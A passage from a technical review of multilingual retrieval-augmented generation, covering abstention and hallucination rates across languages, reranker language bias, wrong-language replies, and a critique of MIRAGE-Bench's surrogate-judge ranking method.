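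The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal numbers whether a problem was solvable. For all six models, it separated solvable from unsolvable problems best in English. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the lead over Greek was only about 3 to 4 points for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. One classifier trained on all the languages together did at least as well as separate ones. The models therefore seem to represent solvability in much the same way in each language, though slightly less clearly in Greek. It is unclear whether this carries over to reading retrieved passages, since a number missing from a geometry problem differs from a fact missing from ten Wikipedia paragraphs.

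### Do newer models still make the same trade?

Thakur and colleagues' results only cover models up to 2024. NoMIRACL's data and code are public, so anyone can test newer models on it, but most of the later evidence comes from other tests. That evidence suggests that models still trade one error for the other, and that the tendency to be more cautious in low-resource languages is much less general.

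For English, *MARO* cites RefusalBench, a 2026 benchmark in which models answering from supplied passages were often either overconfident or overcautious. It also cites a study finding that adding search can make a model less likely to decline an unanswerable question. In Bakkali and Mudet's small French and English test, the system was overcautious, declining all ten unanswerable questions but also 18 of the 40 answerable ones, which would be an error rate of 45% in NoMIRACL's terms. Ten questions are too few to show that it never hallucinates, because a system that wrongly answered a quarter of unanswerable questions would still decline all ten about one time in eighteen.

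Some models rarely decline to answer, even in a language they handle badly. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) compares Nvidia's Nemotron before and after training for Greek. Given documents that contained the answer, the original model declined only 16 of 3,712 questions, but it got 28.7% right, and about three quarters of its replies contained material that the documents did not support. The adapted model declined 128 and got 64.3% right. Poor reading therefore does not always lead a model to say "I don't know", since the original model read worse but declined less often.

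*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports a similar result. It tested models on tasks such as translation, identifying languages and writing long texts, and explicitly allowed them to refuse tasks they couldn't do reliably. In languages they handled badly, the models often produced poor translations or text in the wrong language instead of refusing.

Outright refusals are also rare in *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark that supplies no passages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English. Across all nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures may reflect the companies' safety policies as much as the models' ability to recognize what they don't know, and they don't show how many questions a careful model should have refused.

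Models also say "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to language or knowledge. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) gave five small models English trivia questions with and without an unrelated English paragraph in front. The models declined between 7% and 35% of the questions without the paragraph and between 42% and 99.8% with it. For a version of Mistral-7B slightly older than the one in the table, the share declined rose from 10% to 86%.

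Marwah and colleagues think the models mistook the task for a reading test and looked for the answer in the paragraph. If so, "I don't know" was a reasonable reply for a reading test. So a developer who sees many refusals in Swahili should check whether the model understood the instructions before concluding that it can't read the passages. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and larger models may make this mistake less often.

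### Unsupported answers

A made-up answer is worse for a user than a false claim that an answer exists. Two studies measured how often models write unsupported material in different languages, and their results conflict on whether this happens more often in low-resource languages.

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), Thoresen and Smart gave five models Wikipedia articles and questions about them. Each answer appears word for word in the article, so no question requires a model to abstain. A classifier marked each part of a reply as supported or unsupported. The table shows the percentage of replies with any unsupported text.

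| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Every model did best in English and worst in Icelandic. On NoMIRACL, by contrast, Mistral-7B had a lower hallucination rate in Swahili than in English, but the two tests measure different things. A model that often replies "I don't know" will look safe on NoMIRACL but may still invent details when it does answer.

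The Icelandic figures are probably too high. Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier may wrongly flag more text in low-resource languages. They trained it on errors that GPT-5-mini had inserted into correct answers, and such examples are likely to be worse in Icelandic. The classifier was about 90% accurate in both Danish and German, so its mistakes are less likely to explain the gap between those two languages.

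However, in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found that the rate of unsupported text relative to answer length seemed unrelated to how much text a language has online. They tested long answers to 51,133 prompts in 30 languages. Models produced more unsupported text in high-resource languages, but only because they wrote longer answers in them. Smaller models and models that supported more languages had higher rates.

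This study is broader and adjusts its estimates for the detector's precision and recall in each language. However, for 25 of the 30 languages, the researchers measured precision and recall on errors that GPT-4 had inserted. In the five languages with human labels, the detector did much worse on those labels than on GPT-4's. In German, its F1 score fell from 89.5 to 65.0. If the detector also misses more real errors in low-resource languages than its results on the inserted errors suggest, the adjustment would be too small and could hide a real difference between languages.

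## What goes wrong when the question and the passages are in different languages?

For many questions in smaller languages, the answer appears only in text in another language. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, searched Wikipedia separately in each language of two translated datasets and kept the questions whose reference answer appeared in at least one passage. For 88% of the remaining Khmer questions in MKQA and 91% of the remaining Yoruba questions in Global-MMLU (a set of translated exam questions), the answer appeared only in passages in other languages. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because a passage that spelled a name differently from the reference answer did not count.

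Speakers of major languages also gain from sources in other languages. Liu and colleagues took real questions that people in Germany, Japan and Spain had asked language models. For each question, they ran one Google search in the user's language and one in English, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the results contained enough information for a satisfactory answer. In Japan, the Japanese results were enough for 61.1% of questions, the English results for 44.3%, and the two sets together for 68.3%. In Germany, the combined results were enough for 71.5%, compared with 59.8% for the German results alone. Part of the gain may come simply from having more results.

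Searching in more languages can raise scores for most question languages but lower them for English. When Chirkova and colleagues searched Wikipedia in thirteen languages instead of English alone, MKQA scores rose in eleven of the twelve other languages but fell from 70.2 to 68.5 in English. On the English questions of TyDi QA, they fell from 64.2 to 59.4. If English Wikipedia already contains the answer, passages from the twelve other Wikipedias can only displace the passages that contain it.

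### Reranking and the best available passages

*All Languages Matter*, from April 2026, measures a bias in rerankers similar to the one that retrievers showed in the Arabic-English study of government documents. The researchers used about 2,700 MKQA questions in thirteen languages and a single collection of Wikipedia passages in the same languages. The BGE-M3 retriever found fifty passages per question, a reranker chose five, and Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answer.

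About 60% of the passages that the BGE reranker chose were in English or the language of the question, according to the results section, though the figure in the introduction is above 70%. This preference could be sensible given MKQA's English origins, so the researchers tried to estimate how good the answers could have been with the best of the fifty passages.

They grouped the fifty passages by language and had the reranker pick the best five in each. The model then wrote a separate answer for each language, and only the highest-scoring answer counted. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, scored by matching three-letter sequences.

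| Question language | Reranker's five passages | Best single language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Finnish | 58.1 | 73.4 |
| Arabic | 32.7 | 53.6 |
| Chinese | 21.7 | 33.8 |
| Average of 13 languages | 48.9 | 63.6 |

The average gap is almost 15 points, but this is an upper estimate because the second method gives the model up to thirteen attempts and uses the reference answer to pick the best one. That would raise the score even if the reranker treated all languages alike. One could check this by dividing the fifty passages into random groups of the same sizes and again counting only the best answer. If that score came close to 63.6, language would have little to do with the gap.

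The researchers also conclude that the best evidence comes from many languages rather than mainly from one. However, they split the credit evenly when several languages led to equally good answers, so an easy fact that appears in ten Wikipedias would look like evidence from ten languages, although any one would have been enough.

Their remedy, LAURA, trains the reranker on passages that have led to good answers. For each question in a set separate from the test set, the researchers retrieved a hundred passages and took the reranker's top five in every language, so that English passages could not dominate the selection. Four language models answered the questions from these passages. The researchers kept the languages that led to the best answers, tested the passages in those languages one at a time, and kept the ones that gave the models an average score above 0.8 out of 1. They trained the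 rerankers to place these passages above the others.

After this training, answers improved by 1.0 point with the BGE reranker and by about 2 points with a small Qwen reranker. On a standard measure, the distance between the BGE reranker's language mix and the estimated best mix fell from 0.203 to 0.090. The Qwen reranker's distance fell only from 0.141 to 0.129, yet its answers improved more. LAURA's gains therefore probably come mostly from better judgment of relevance in general, and correcting the language mix seems to improve answers much less than the 15-point gap suggests.

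### When a preference for the user's language helps

It is sometimes useful for a retriever or reranker to favor passages in the question's language. If the same facts are available in Greek and German, a Greek speaker is better off with the Greek passage, which they can read and check. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this preference separately from the ability to find the right content.

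They used three collections in which the same passage exists in several languages, up to 122 of them. For each question, they compared the retriever's scores for all the versions of the right passage and checked whether the version in the question's language came first. The language preference rate (LPR) is the share of questions for which it did:

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{\text{questions whose own-language version scores highest}}{\text{all questions}}$$

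They also calculated ordinary nDCG, which treats every version of the right passage as equally relevant. The next table shows both measures for six of the 33 retrievers they tested, on a collection in twelve languages. A retriever that chose among the versions at random would have an LPR of about 8%.

| Retriever | nDCG | LPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 94.6 | 84.1 |
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 94.9 | 51.5 |
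| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9 |
| BM25 | 23.3 | 98.8 |

The multilingual-e5-large retriever almost always ranks the version in the user's language first, but it is worse at finding versions in other languages. This does harm mainly when the answer exists only in a foreign language, because the retriever is then more likely to miss it, which fits Multilingual-E5's poor results in the Arabic-English study. Across all 33 retrievers, those with a higher nDCG tended to have a lower LPR, but the first row of the table shows that this trade-off is not inevitable.

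Jang and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the difference. Multilingual-e5's training data paired questions with passages in the same language, while Qwen3-Embedding's included pairs in different languages. The retrievers also differ in size and design, so only a controlled experiment could confirm this.

A high LPR can also result from poor search. BM25 ranks passages in the question's language higher because they share more words with it. In the 122-language collection, BM25 had an LPR of about 90%, but for 44% of questions its top result was in the right language and had the wrong content.

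In a small test of the answering stage, Jang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the relevant passage either in English or in the language of the question. With the passage in the question's language, the model answered more accurately and was much more likely to reply in that language. Preferring passages in the user's language therefore helps when the passages are equally good, but hurts when a useless passage in that language displaces a useful one in another. LPR covers only the first case, and the share of English and question-language passages in *All Languages Matter* does not distinguish between the two cases.

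### Reading a passage in another language

Qi and colleagues tested whether four small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, could use the right passage when given it in a different language from the question. The next table shows the models' average scores on MKQA questions in 24 languages. The scoring accepted correct answers in the wrong language because the aim was to measure understanding. "Relevant" passages contain the reference answer and "distracting" ones do not.

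| Passages given to the model | Aya-Expanse-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 34.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| One relevant, in the question's language | 73.6 | 59.9 | 65.5 | 70.6 |
| One relevant, in another language | 71.1 | 56.5 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| One relevant and three distracting, all in other languages | 47.7 | 38.9 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| One relevant in another language, three distracting in the question's | 47.0 | 39.4 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
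| Three relevant, in other languages | 77.7 | 65.3 | 75.3 | 75.9 |

A foreign passage lowered the models' scores by at most 4 points, while three distracting passages lowered them by between 9 and 24. Three relevant foreign passages helped more than one in the question's language, which is a good reason to search across languages if the search is accurate. The number of distracting passages mattered far more than their language, though those in the question's language usually did slightly more harm than foreign ones.

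On Global-MMLU, the models only had to choose one of four letters, so they could not lose points by replying in the wrong language. The passage's language made almost no difference. Aya scored 55.0 either way, and the largest loss was 1.4 points, for Qwen. Qi and colleagues conclude that understanding foreign-language passages is not the main obstacle. But even passages in the question's language raised scores by only 5 to 8 points, which left little room for a loss to show.

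Qi and colleagues also used XQuAD, which has each passage in twelve languages. The models did considerably better when the passage was in the same language as the question. This was partly because the scoring required the exact reference text and rejected paraphrases and alternative spellings of names. Across all combinations of languages, accuracy depended much more on the language of the question than on that of the passage, which suggests that the models find writing the answer harder than reading the passage.

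### Combining evidence from two languages

XRAG's questions are harder because each one needs facts from two articles. Liu and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. A panel of three language models judged the answers, and a reply in the wrong language counted as incorrect.

In the mixed-language setting, half the articles are in English and half are in the question's language. All five models did worse in this setting than on an English version of the test, which used the original English questions and translated the non-English articles with Google Translate. To find the cause, the researchers changed the test into its English version one step at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, averaged over the four languages.

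| Test version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral-large | Command-R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixed-language test | 57.6 | 44.0 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| Question and answer in English | 58.3 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Supporting articles also in English | 61.2 | 46.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Distracting articles also in English | 61.6 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

Translating the supporting articles produced the largest gain for every model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is reasoning over evidence in different languages rather than writing in a language other than English.

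That holds for the average but not for every language. Switching the question and answer from Arabic to English raised all four models' scores by 3 to 8 points, while switching from Spanish to English lowered them by 2 to 6 points, so the effects largely cancel out in the average. For GPT-4o in Arabic, changing the language of the question and answer mattered about as much as translating the supporting articles. With only 300 questions per language, a 3-point change is nine questions, but all four models moved in the same direction for each language.

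Reading across languages looks like a bigger problem in XRAG than in Qi and colleagues' tests, probably because XRAG's task is harder. Finding one fact in a passage in another language is easier than comparing a date in a German article with one in an English article.

Translating the passages seems to help even with simple questions. In Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026), *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, Llama-3-8B scored 53.1 on MKQA with passages in many languages. It scored 57.2 when Google Translate first translated the passages into English, and 58.5 when GPT-4o did. Translating the question into English and searching only English Wikipedia scored 41.4. A mistranslated question leads the search to the wrong passages, and an English search also misses everything that exists only in other languages.

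### Questions about images

*M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) extends the problem to questions about pictures. The benchmark has more than 80,000 pairs of images and questions in 42 languages, about food, traditions, plants and other subjects that vary by culture. In one example, models misidentified a photo of the Indian lemon rice dish chitranna as "yellow rice" or "biryani" until a search supplied the right information.

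To test reading separately from search, the researchers gave eleven models a text with the information they needed, first in English and then in the language of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the texts, and human annotators checked the translations. The models chose from set answers, so replying in the wrong language did not in itself count as an error.

English texts worked better, especially for low-resource languages. Accuracy fell by as much as 32.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL 32B when the text was in a low-resource language instead of English. Pangea, which was trained specifically on multilingual and multicultural material, lost up to 28.8 points. Translating only the instructions had a smaller effect, mostly 1 to 2 points in high-resource languages and more in low-resource ones.

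These losses occurred because the models read English much better. A mismatch between the languages of the question and the evidence can't explain them, because the translation removed that mismatch. This result seems to contradict Jang and colleagues' small test, in which a passage in the question's language worked better than an English one, but that test included no low-resource languages. A system for Yoruba speakers might do best to show the user a Yoruba passage and give the model an English translation of it.

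The 32-point figure is probably higher than a real system would show. The dataset with the largest losses had no human-written texts, so the researchers gave a model the correct answer for each image and had it write a caption. Such a caption is more helpful than most search results, so the model being tested loses more points if it can't read it.

Anugraha and colleagues also found that smaller models lost less than larger ones. The smaller models tended to answer in English even when the prompt was in another language, while the larger ones tried to answer fully in that language and made more mistakes.

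### Replies in the wrong language

A model may understand the evidence and still reply in a language that the user can't read. Chirkova and colleagues measured this in 2024 with Command-R, a multilingual model designed for RAG. Given a short English instruction and no passages, it replied in the user's language 94% of the time in Korean, 85% in French and 89% in Russian. With passages from English Wikipedia, these rates dropped to between 42% and 54%.

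The researchers then tried different instructions. The table shows how often Command-R used the right language when all the passages were in English.

| Instruction | Korean | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer briefly | 54.3 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Answer briefly, in the language of the question | 67.8 | 64.3 | 53.5 |
| Answer briefly, in Korean (or French, or Russian) | 96.8 | 89.6 | 80.6 |
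| The same instruction, translated into that language | 100 | 98.6 | 96.5 |

Naming the language worked much better than asking for "the same language as the question", and translating the whole instruction worked best. The Russian answers also improved from 32.5 to 53.2 on the three-letter measure. But translating the instruction did not help every model. SOLAR, a mainly English model, replied in Korean 83% of the time when the instruction to do so was in English and only 69% when it was in Korean. A developer who translates instructions also needs someone to check them in every language and a program that picks the right one for each user.

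A reply can be in the right language overall and still contain English names. Chirkova and colleagues manually checked fifty Command-R replies per language and found that five of the Russian replies and six of the Chinese ones gave correct answers but wrote names in English. An extra instruction to write names in the user's alphabet helped a little.

XRAG showed the same problem in 2025. When all the articles were in English, all five models sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages. GPT-4o and Command-R+ did this least often and Mistral-large most often. Mistral-large's accuracy fell from 43.3% on the English questions to 18.9% on the Arabic ones, and wrong-language replies may account for much of that drop. Liu and colleagues told the models to reply in the same language as the question. In Chirkova and colleagues' comparison, this instruction worked less well than naming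 the language, so naming it might have prevented some of the errors.

Wrong-language replies were rare in XRAG's mixed-language setting, where half the articles were in the question's language. But in Ranaldi and colleagues' study, models replied in the right language less often when the passages were in mixed languages than when they had all been translated into English. The mixtures differed because Ranaldi and colleagues searched many languages at once, so a question in Finnish might come with passages in French, Russian and Arabic and none in Finnish. A few passages in the user's language may be enough to keep the reply in that language, which would be another reason for a retriever to include some.

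Researchers call this problem language drift. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) explains how it can spread through a whole reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and English text in the prompt makes English tokens more likely. Each English word the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, which makes the next word even more likely to be English.

According to the same paper, from July 2026, language drift is still common in customer service systems with English-only documentation, but its experiments used fairly small models. The largest models of 2026 may well follow a clear instruction more reliably, but none of the studies in this section measured how often they reply in the wrong language.

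### Training models to search and answer across languages

Better instructions cannot fix a model that writes a language badly or searches in the wrong places. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) train models to search and write together. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several replies, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In their method, LcRL, a group of replies answers the same question in different languages, and training uses each reply's score relative to the group's average.

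The model decides whether to search. Its first search covers Wikipedia in the question's language, its second covers all the other languages, and any further ones cover English. The score combines the three-letter measure with a penalty for similar wrong answers, to stop the model from repeating the same mistake in every language.

The researchers trained three Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and report competitive results, including in languages they left out of the training. The shared average may be a weakness. A Chinese or Thai reply typically gets a lower three-letter score than a French one, so the training could discourage a reply that is good for its language.

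*Distill Where the Student Goes* proposes a different remedy, for systems whose passages are all in English. It combines a similar score with guidance from a larger model, which estimates what should come next at each point in the smaller model's own replies. Training on the score alone sometimes worsened language drift, by up to 27 points, and adding the larger model's guidance prevented this.

### What an English-only test could have detected

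An English-only test could have detected the harm from distracting passages. In the English version of XRAG, GPT-4o answered 75.4% of the questions correctly with only the two supporting articles and 62.4% with six distracting ones added. That 13-point loss is almost twice its average loss when the questions were in other languages and the articles stayed in English. The same test would also have shown that models have trouble combining two articles, since people answered 85% of a sample of the English questions correctly.

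A test with only English passages can't show whether a retriever or reranker favors English, or whether a model can use evidence in Arabic. English scores are also a poor guide to which models do best when the question and the passages are in different languages. Of the five models in XRAG, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest English score, by half a point, but the second-highest score on Arabic questions about the same English articles.

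English-only testing would have completely missed replies in the wrong language. In Chirkova and colleagues' tests with passages from English Wikipedia, Llama-2-7B replied in English to 100% of the English questions but in Russian to only 0.8% of the Russian ones.

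## How does MIRAGE-Bench rank models in eighteen languages?

In MIRAGE-Bench, released in 2024 and presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, Thakur and colleagues use an LLM judge to grade a small sample of the answers and train a much cheaper program to predict the resulting scores. Few research groups can hire people to grade long answers in eighteen languages, and the cost of using an LLM judge for every answer rises quickly with the number of models.

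### The task

The benchmark has 11,195 evaluation questions from MIRACL. Each comes with oracle passages, some of which MIRACL's annotators labeled relevant and some not. Nineteen language models from 2024 or earlier answer in the language of the question and cite the passages by number.

Thakur (2026), in *Benchmarks, Data, and Evaluation for Robust Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives an example in Hindi in which the question is how many characters binary language has. The first passage explains that binary code uses two symbols, usually 0 and 1. The sample reply gives a reason, citing passage 1, and then answers in one sentence that there are two characters.

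MIRAGE-Bench has no retrieval stage, so it can't show whether a system would have found the passage on binary code. It also doesn't test whether models abstain when no passage is relevant, because MIRACL kept only questions with at least one relevant passage. The questions and passages are always in the same language.

### Seven groups of features

Thakur and colleagues first score every reply with seven groups of automatic measures, which they call heuristic features.

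| Feature group | What it measures | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Language detection | Whether the reply is in the right language | A language identification program |
| Citation quality | Whether the reply cites the relevant passages | MIRACL's relevance judgments |
| Support | Whether the cited passages back the reply | A model that checks whether one text follows from another |
| Reranker score | How well the cited passages match the question | A reranker |
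| Lexical answer overlap | How many words the reply shares with a reference answer | GPT-4's answer |
| LLM-graded overlap | Whether the reply agrees in meaning with the reference answer | GPT-4's answer and an open-weight language model |
| Fluency | Whether the reply reads well | An open-weight language model |

Citation quality is the only measure based directly on human labels. MIRACL has no written answers, so both overlap measures use GPT-4's reply as the reference. If GPT-4 gets a question wrong, a correct reply loses points for differing from it. GPT-4 is also one of the nineteen models being ranked, so its replies are compared with themselves and overlap perfectly.

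A bad reply can easily score well on any one of these measures. A model that copies out the relevant passage and cites it would do well on the first four without answering the question, and a fluent reply can be wrong. Any ranking based on these measures therefore needs a rule for combining them, which Thakur and colleagues derive from GPT-4o's preferences.

### Paired comparisons

GPT-4o receives a question, its passages and two models' replies, and picks the better reply or declares a tie. Thakur and colleagues' software shows the two replies in random order, a standard precaution because LLM judges may favor whichever reply comes first.

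Nineteen models form 171 pairs, and comparing every pair on a single question costs $5 to $10. Doing this for all 11,195 questions would take 1.9 million comparisons and cost $56,000 to $112,000. Thakur and colleagues therefore used only 100 questions per language, which still requires about 308,000 comparisons and costs $9,000 to $18,000. According to their project page, they found it necessary to compare every pair, so they could not reduce the cost further by skipping some.

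The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Forty models would form 780 pairs, more than four times the 171 that nineteen models form.

### From verdicts to scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into one strength score for each model. If model A has the score $a$ and model B has the score $b$, the probability that A's reply wins is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

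Two models with equal scores each win half the time. Thakur illustrates the method with three models that score 2.24, 2.01 and 1.34. By the formula, the first beats the second 56% of the time and the third 71% of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change these percentages. A program sets the scores by searching for the values that make GPT-4o's actual verdicts most probable.

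MIRAGE-Bench compares every pair of models on the same questions, so counting wins, with a tie as half a win, would rank the models in the same order as Bradley-Terry scores. Bradley-Terry scores also show how far apart the models are, but they assume that a single number can describe a model's strength in a language. No set of scores can represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

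Thakur and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate how much the scores would vary with a different hundred questions. In the usual form of this method, a program draws a hundred questions at random from the original hundred, so that some appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. It then fits the scores again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's scores form an interval. If two models' intervals overlap heavily, their order could easily be due to chance.

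The interval reflects only the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. If GPT-4o consistently favors a certain style of reply, that preference will appear in every resample and won't widen the interval.

### The surrogate judge

The surrogate judge is a program that predicts a model's Bradley-Terry score from features of its replies. A developer can calculate these features for a new model and get an estimated score without paying for any GPT-4o comparisons.

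Thakur and colleagues use a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether fluency is above a certain value, and ends in a predicted score. The program builds each tree from a different random sample of the training data and averages the trees' predictions. A forest can learn that fluency matters only if the reply is in the right language. Linear regression, the simplest alternative, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can't learn this unless someone manually adds a feature that combines the two.

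Nineteen models provide only nineteen training examples per language, each pairing a set of features with a score. Bootstrapping adds more by resampling the questions, which gives each model slightly different features and scores each time. A hundred resamples produce 1,900 examples, all near-copies of the original nineteen, so the random forest can learn how scores vary with the choice of questions but very little about how other models behave.

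### What a Kendall's tau of 0.909 means

To check the surrogate, Thakur and colleagues compared its ranking of the nineteen models with the ranking from GPT-4o's verdicts. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one first:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

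Suppose GPT-4o ranks four models A, B, C, D and the surrogate ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, only B and C are in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If the surrogate had instead ranked them D, A, B, C, three pairs would be in the opposite order and tau would be zero. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

The average over the eighteen languages was 0.909, which means that the surrogate ordered about eight of the 171 pairs in each language differently from GPT-4o. Some of these may be pairs of models that GPT-4o could barely separate, in which case the disagreement hardly matters.

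However, the surrogate was trained on seventeen of the nineteen models. A random forest reproduces its training examples closely, so it should order most of the 136 pairs among those seventeen models correctly whether or not it generalizes. The other 35 pairs include at least one of the two unseen models. A surrogate that reproduced the seventeen scores perfectly and ordered the other 35 pairs at random would still average a tau of about 0.80.

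The reported figure is clearly better than that. Even if all eight mistakes were among the 35 pairs with an unseen model, the surrogate would have ordered 78% of those pairs correctly. But some of those pairs are probably easy, since almost any measure would rank a very strong model above a very weak one. Two unseen models are too few to show how well the surrogate would rank another.

### Four unseen models

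In a harder test, Thakur and colleagues trained the surrogate on fifteen models and had it predict the scores of the other four. They report R-squared, which compares the prediction errors with those of a very simple rule:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual score} - \text{predicted score})^2}{\sum (\text{actual score} - \text{mean actual score})^2}$$

Perfect predictions give a value of 1. Predicting the four models' mean score for every model gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative value.

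The random forest worked well in Telugu, where it predicted the scores of models it had not been trained on with an R-squared of 0.83. In Russian and Japanese, where the R-squared was 0.07 and −0.03, its predictions were about as accurate as using the average score.

R-squared can be low even when the surrogate ranks the held-out models in the right order. If the four models' actual scores were 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the surrogate predicted each about 1.1 too low, R-squared would be zero although their order was correct. They would still be in the wrong places relative to the other fifteen, which is a serious fault in a leaderboard. R-squared also drops when the held-out models are close in strength, because small errors are then large compared with the differences between them. With only four models, one bad prediction can determine the result.

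The surrogate does best in Telugu, even though Telugu has much less text online than Russian or Japanese, probably because models differ more in Telugu. If some of the nineteen models wrote poor Telugu or answered in English, language detection and fluency would easily separate them from the rest. In Russian and Japanese, most models can write a passable reply, so GPT-4o's preference depends on finer points that the features don't capture. If this is right, the surrogate will get less useful as models improve, because most models will write passable replies in more languages.

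Thakur and colleagues designed the surrogate to be easy to extend. It retrains in minutes on an ordinary processor, and they suggest adding features such as nugget recall, the share of the important facts that a reply includes. Nugget recall might distinguish good replies better than fluency does, but it would require a list of important facts for each question, which MIRACL doesn't have.

### Placing a new model

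The surrogate is mainly meant to rank models that GPT-4o has not judged. Because it is a random forest, each prediction is an average of scores from the training data and can't be higher than the highest of those scores. If a new model is much better than GPT-4o, the surrogate can at most place it about level with the best model it was trained on. Several such models would get similar scores, so their order would mean little. Linear regression doesn't have this limit, but it did badly on the held-out models.

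(The software page nevertheless describes the surrogate judge as a linear regression. Anyone who uses the package should check which method it trains before relying on the scores.)

The alternative is to pay for the comparisons. A twentieth model adds nineteen pairs per question, or 1,900 comparisons for a hundred questions in one language. At the original price, these cost between $56 and $111 per language, and between $1,000 and $2,000 for all eighteen. A company that needs a system for Hindi speakers can easily afford this, and paying is probably the better choice because the surrogate's accuracy varies so much between languages. The surrogate makes more sense for a research group that wants to score dozens of versions of a model during development, when a rough estimate is enough to discard the worst.

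The new comparisons would also need GPT-4o as the judge. A newer judge may assess the same answers differently, so anyone who switched to one would have to repeat the comparisons between the old models as well.

### Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's answers

Thakur and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether small models can learn the task from larger ones. They fine-tuned small models on answers that larger models had generated from passages. The released collection includes one version of Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's answers, another trained on Mixtral-8x22B's, and a version of Llama-3-8B trained on Llama-3-70B's. The best of the fine-tuned models was the Mistral-7B trained on GPT-4o's answers, which the surrogate ranked second.

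GPT-4 and GPT-4o led the original leaderboard, and Llama-3-70B was the best open-weight model. Second place would put the fine-tuned Mistral-7B above a model ten times its size. This is possible because answering from a few supplied passages with citations is a narrow skill, and small models often lose points for formatting errors that training can fix. It would be more surprising in languages that the small model reads poorly. A version of Mistral-7B without this training missed more than half of the answers in NoMIRACL's Swahili passages.

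But the surrogate's ranking is weak evidence for this conclusion. Training taught the model to write like GPT-4o. Two of the surrogate's seven feature groups measure similarity to answers by GPT-4, a closely related model, and the surrogate learned from GPT-4o's judgments how to combine the features. A reply that resembles GPT-4o's could therefore score well without being better for the user. Dietz lists circularity, overfitting and self-preference among the known weaknesses of LLM judges when describing Auto-Judge, a collection of RAG answers and human judgments for testing them.

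The surrogate's training data also included no fine-tuned model of this kind. Among the original nineteen models, a reply with good citations and a high overlap with GPT-4's answer usually came from a strong model, so the surrogate could safely use these features to predict strength. Fine-tuning may improve the features more than it improves the model. Direct comparisons by GPT-4o would show whether the surrogate had overrated the fine-tuned model, but native speakers would have to compare its replies with those of Llama-3-70B to show whether GPT-4o had overrated it too. A few hundred pairs in two or three languages would be enough to confirm or rule out a large difference.

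### The leaderboard since 2024

The leaderboard seems not to have changed since the study was published. The project page mentions 21 models, two more than the study, but the software page lists GPT-4o's judgments for only 19. The two additional models have stored answers and feature scores, so the surrogate can rank them, but nobody has published direct comparisons for them. In March 2026, Thakur still reported a tau of 0.909 and no newer models, and Thakur's publication list in June 2026 included no later version of the benchmark.

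The ranking is therefore of little direct use to someone choosing a model at the end of 2026. The data is more useful because the questions, prompts, replies, feature scores and verdicts are all public. Anyone could repeat the held-out test, leaving out each of the nineteen models in turn, and measure how many places off the surrogate ranks that model in each language. This would show the surrogate's reliability much better than the average tau does, and would require no new comparisons.

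Because the data is public, developers may have trained newer models on the questions and GPT-4o's replies. Models may also score higher because they remember Wikipedia itself, and the benchmark includes no other kind of text to check this. Thakur proposes that future benchmarks keep their questions private and replace them regularly. This would be harder in eighteen languages than in one, since native speakers of each language would have to write new questions and label new passages every time.

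## Can automatic judges be trusted outside English?

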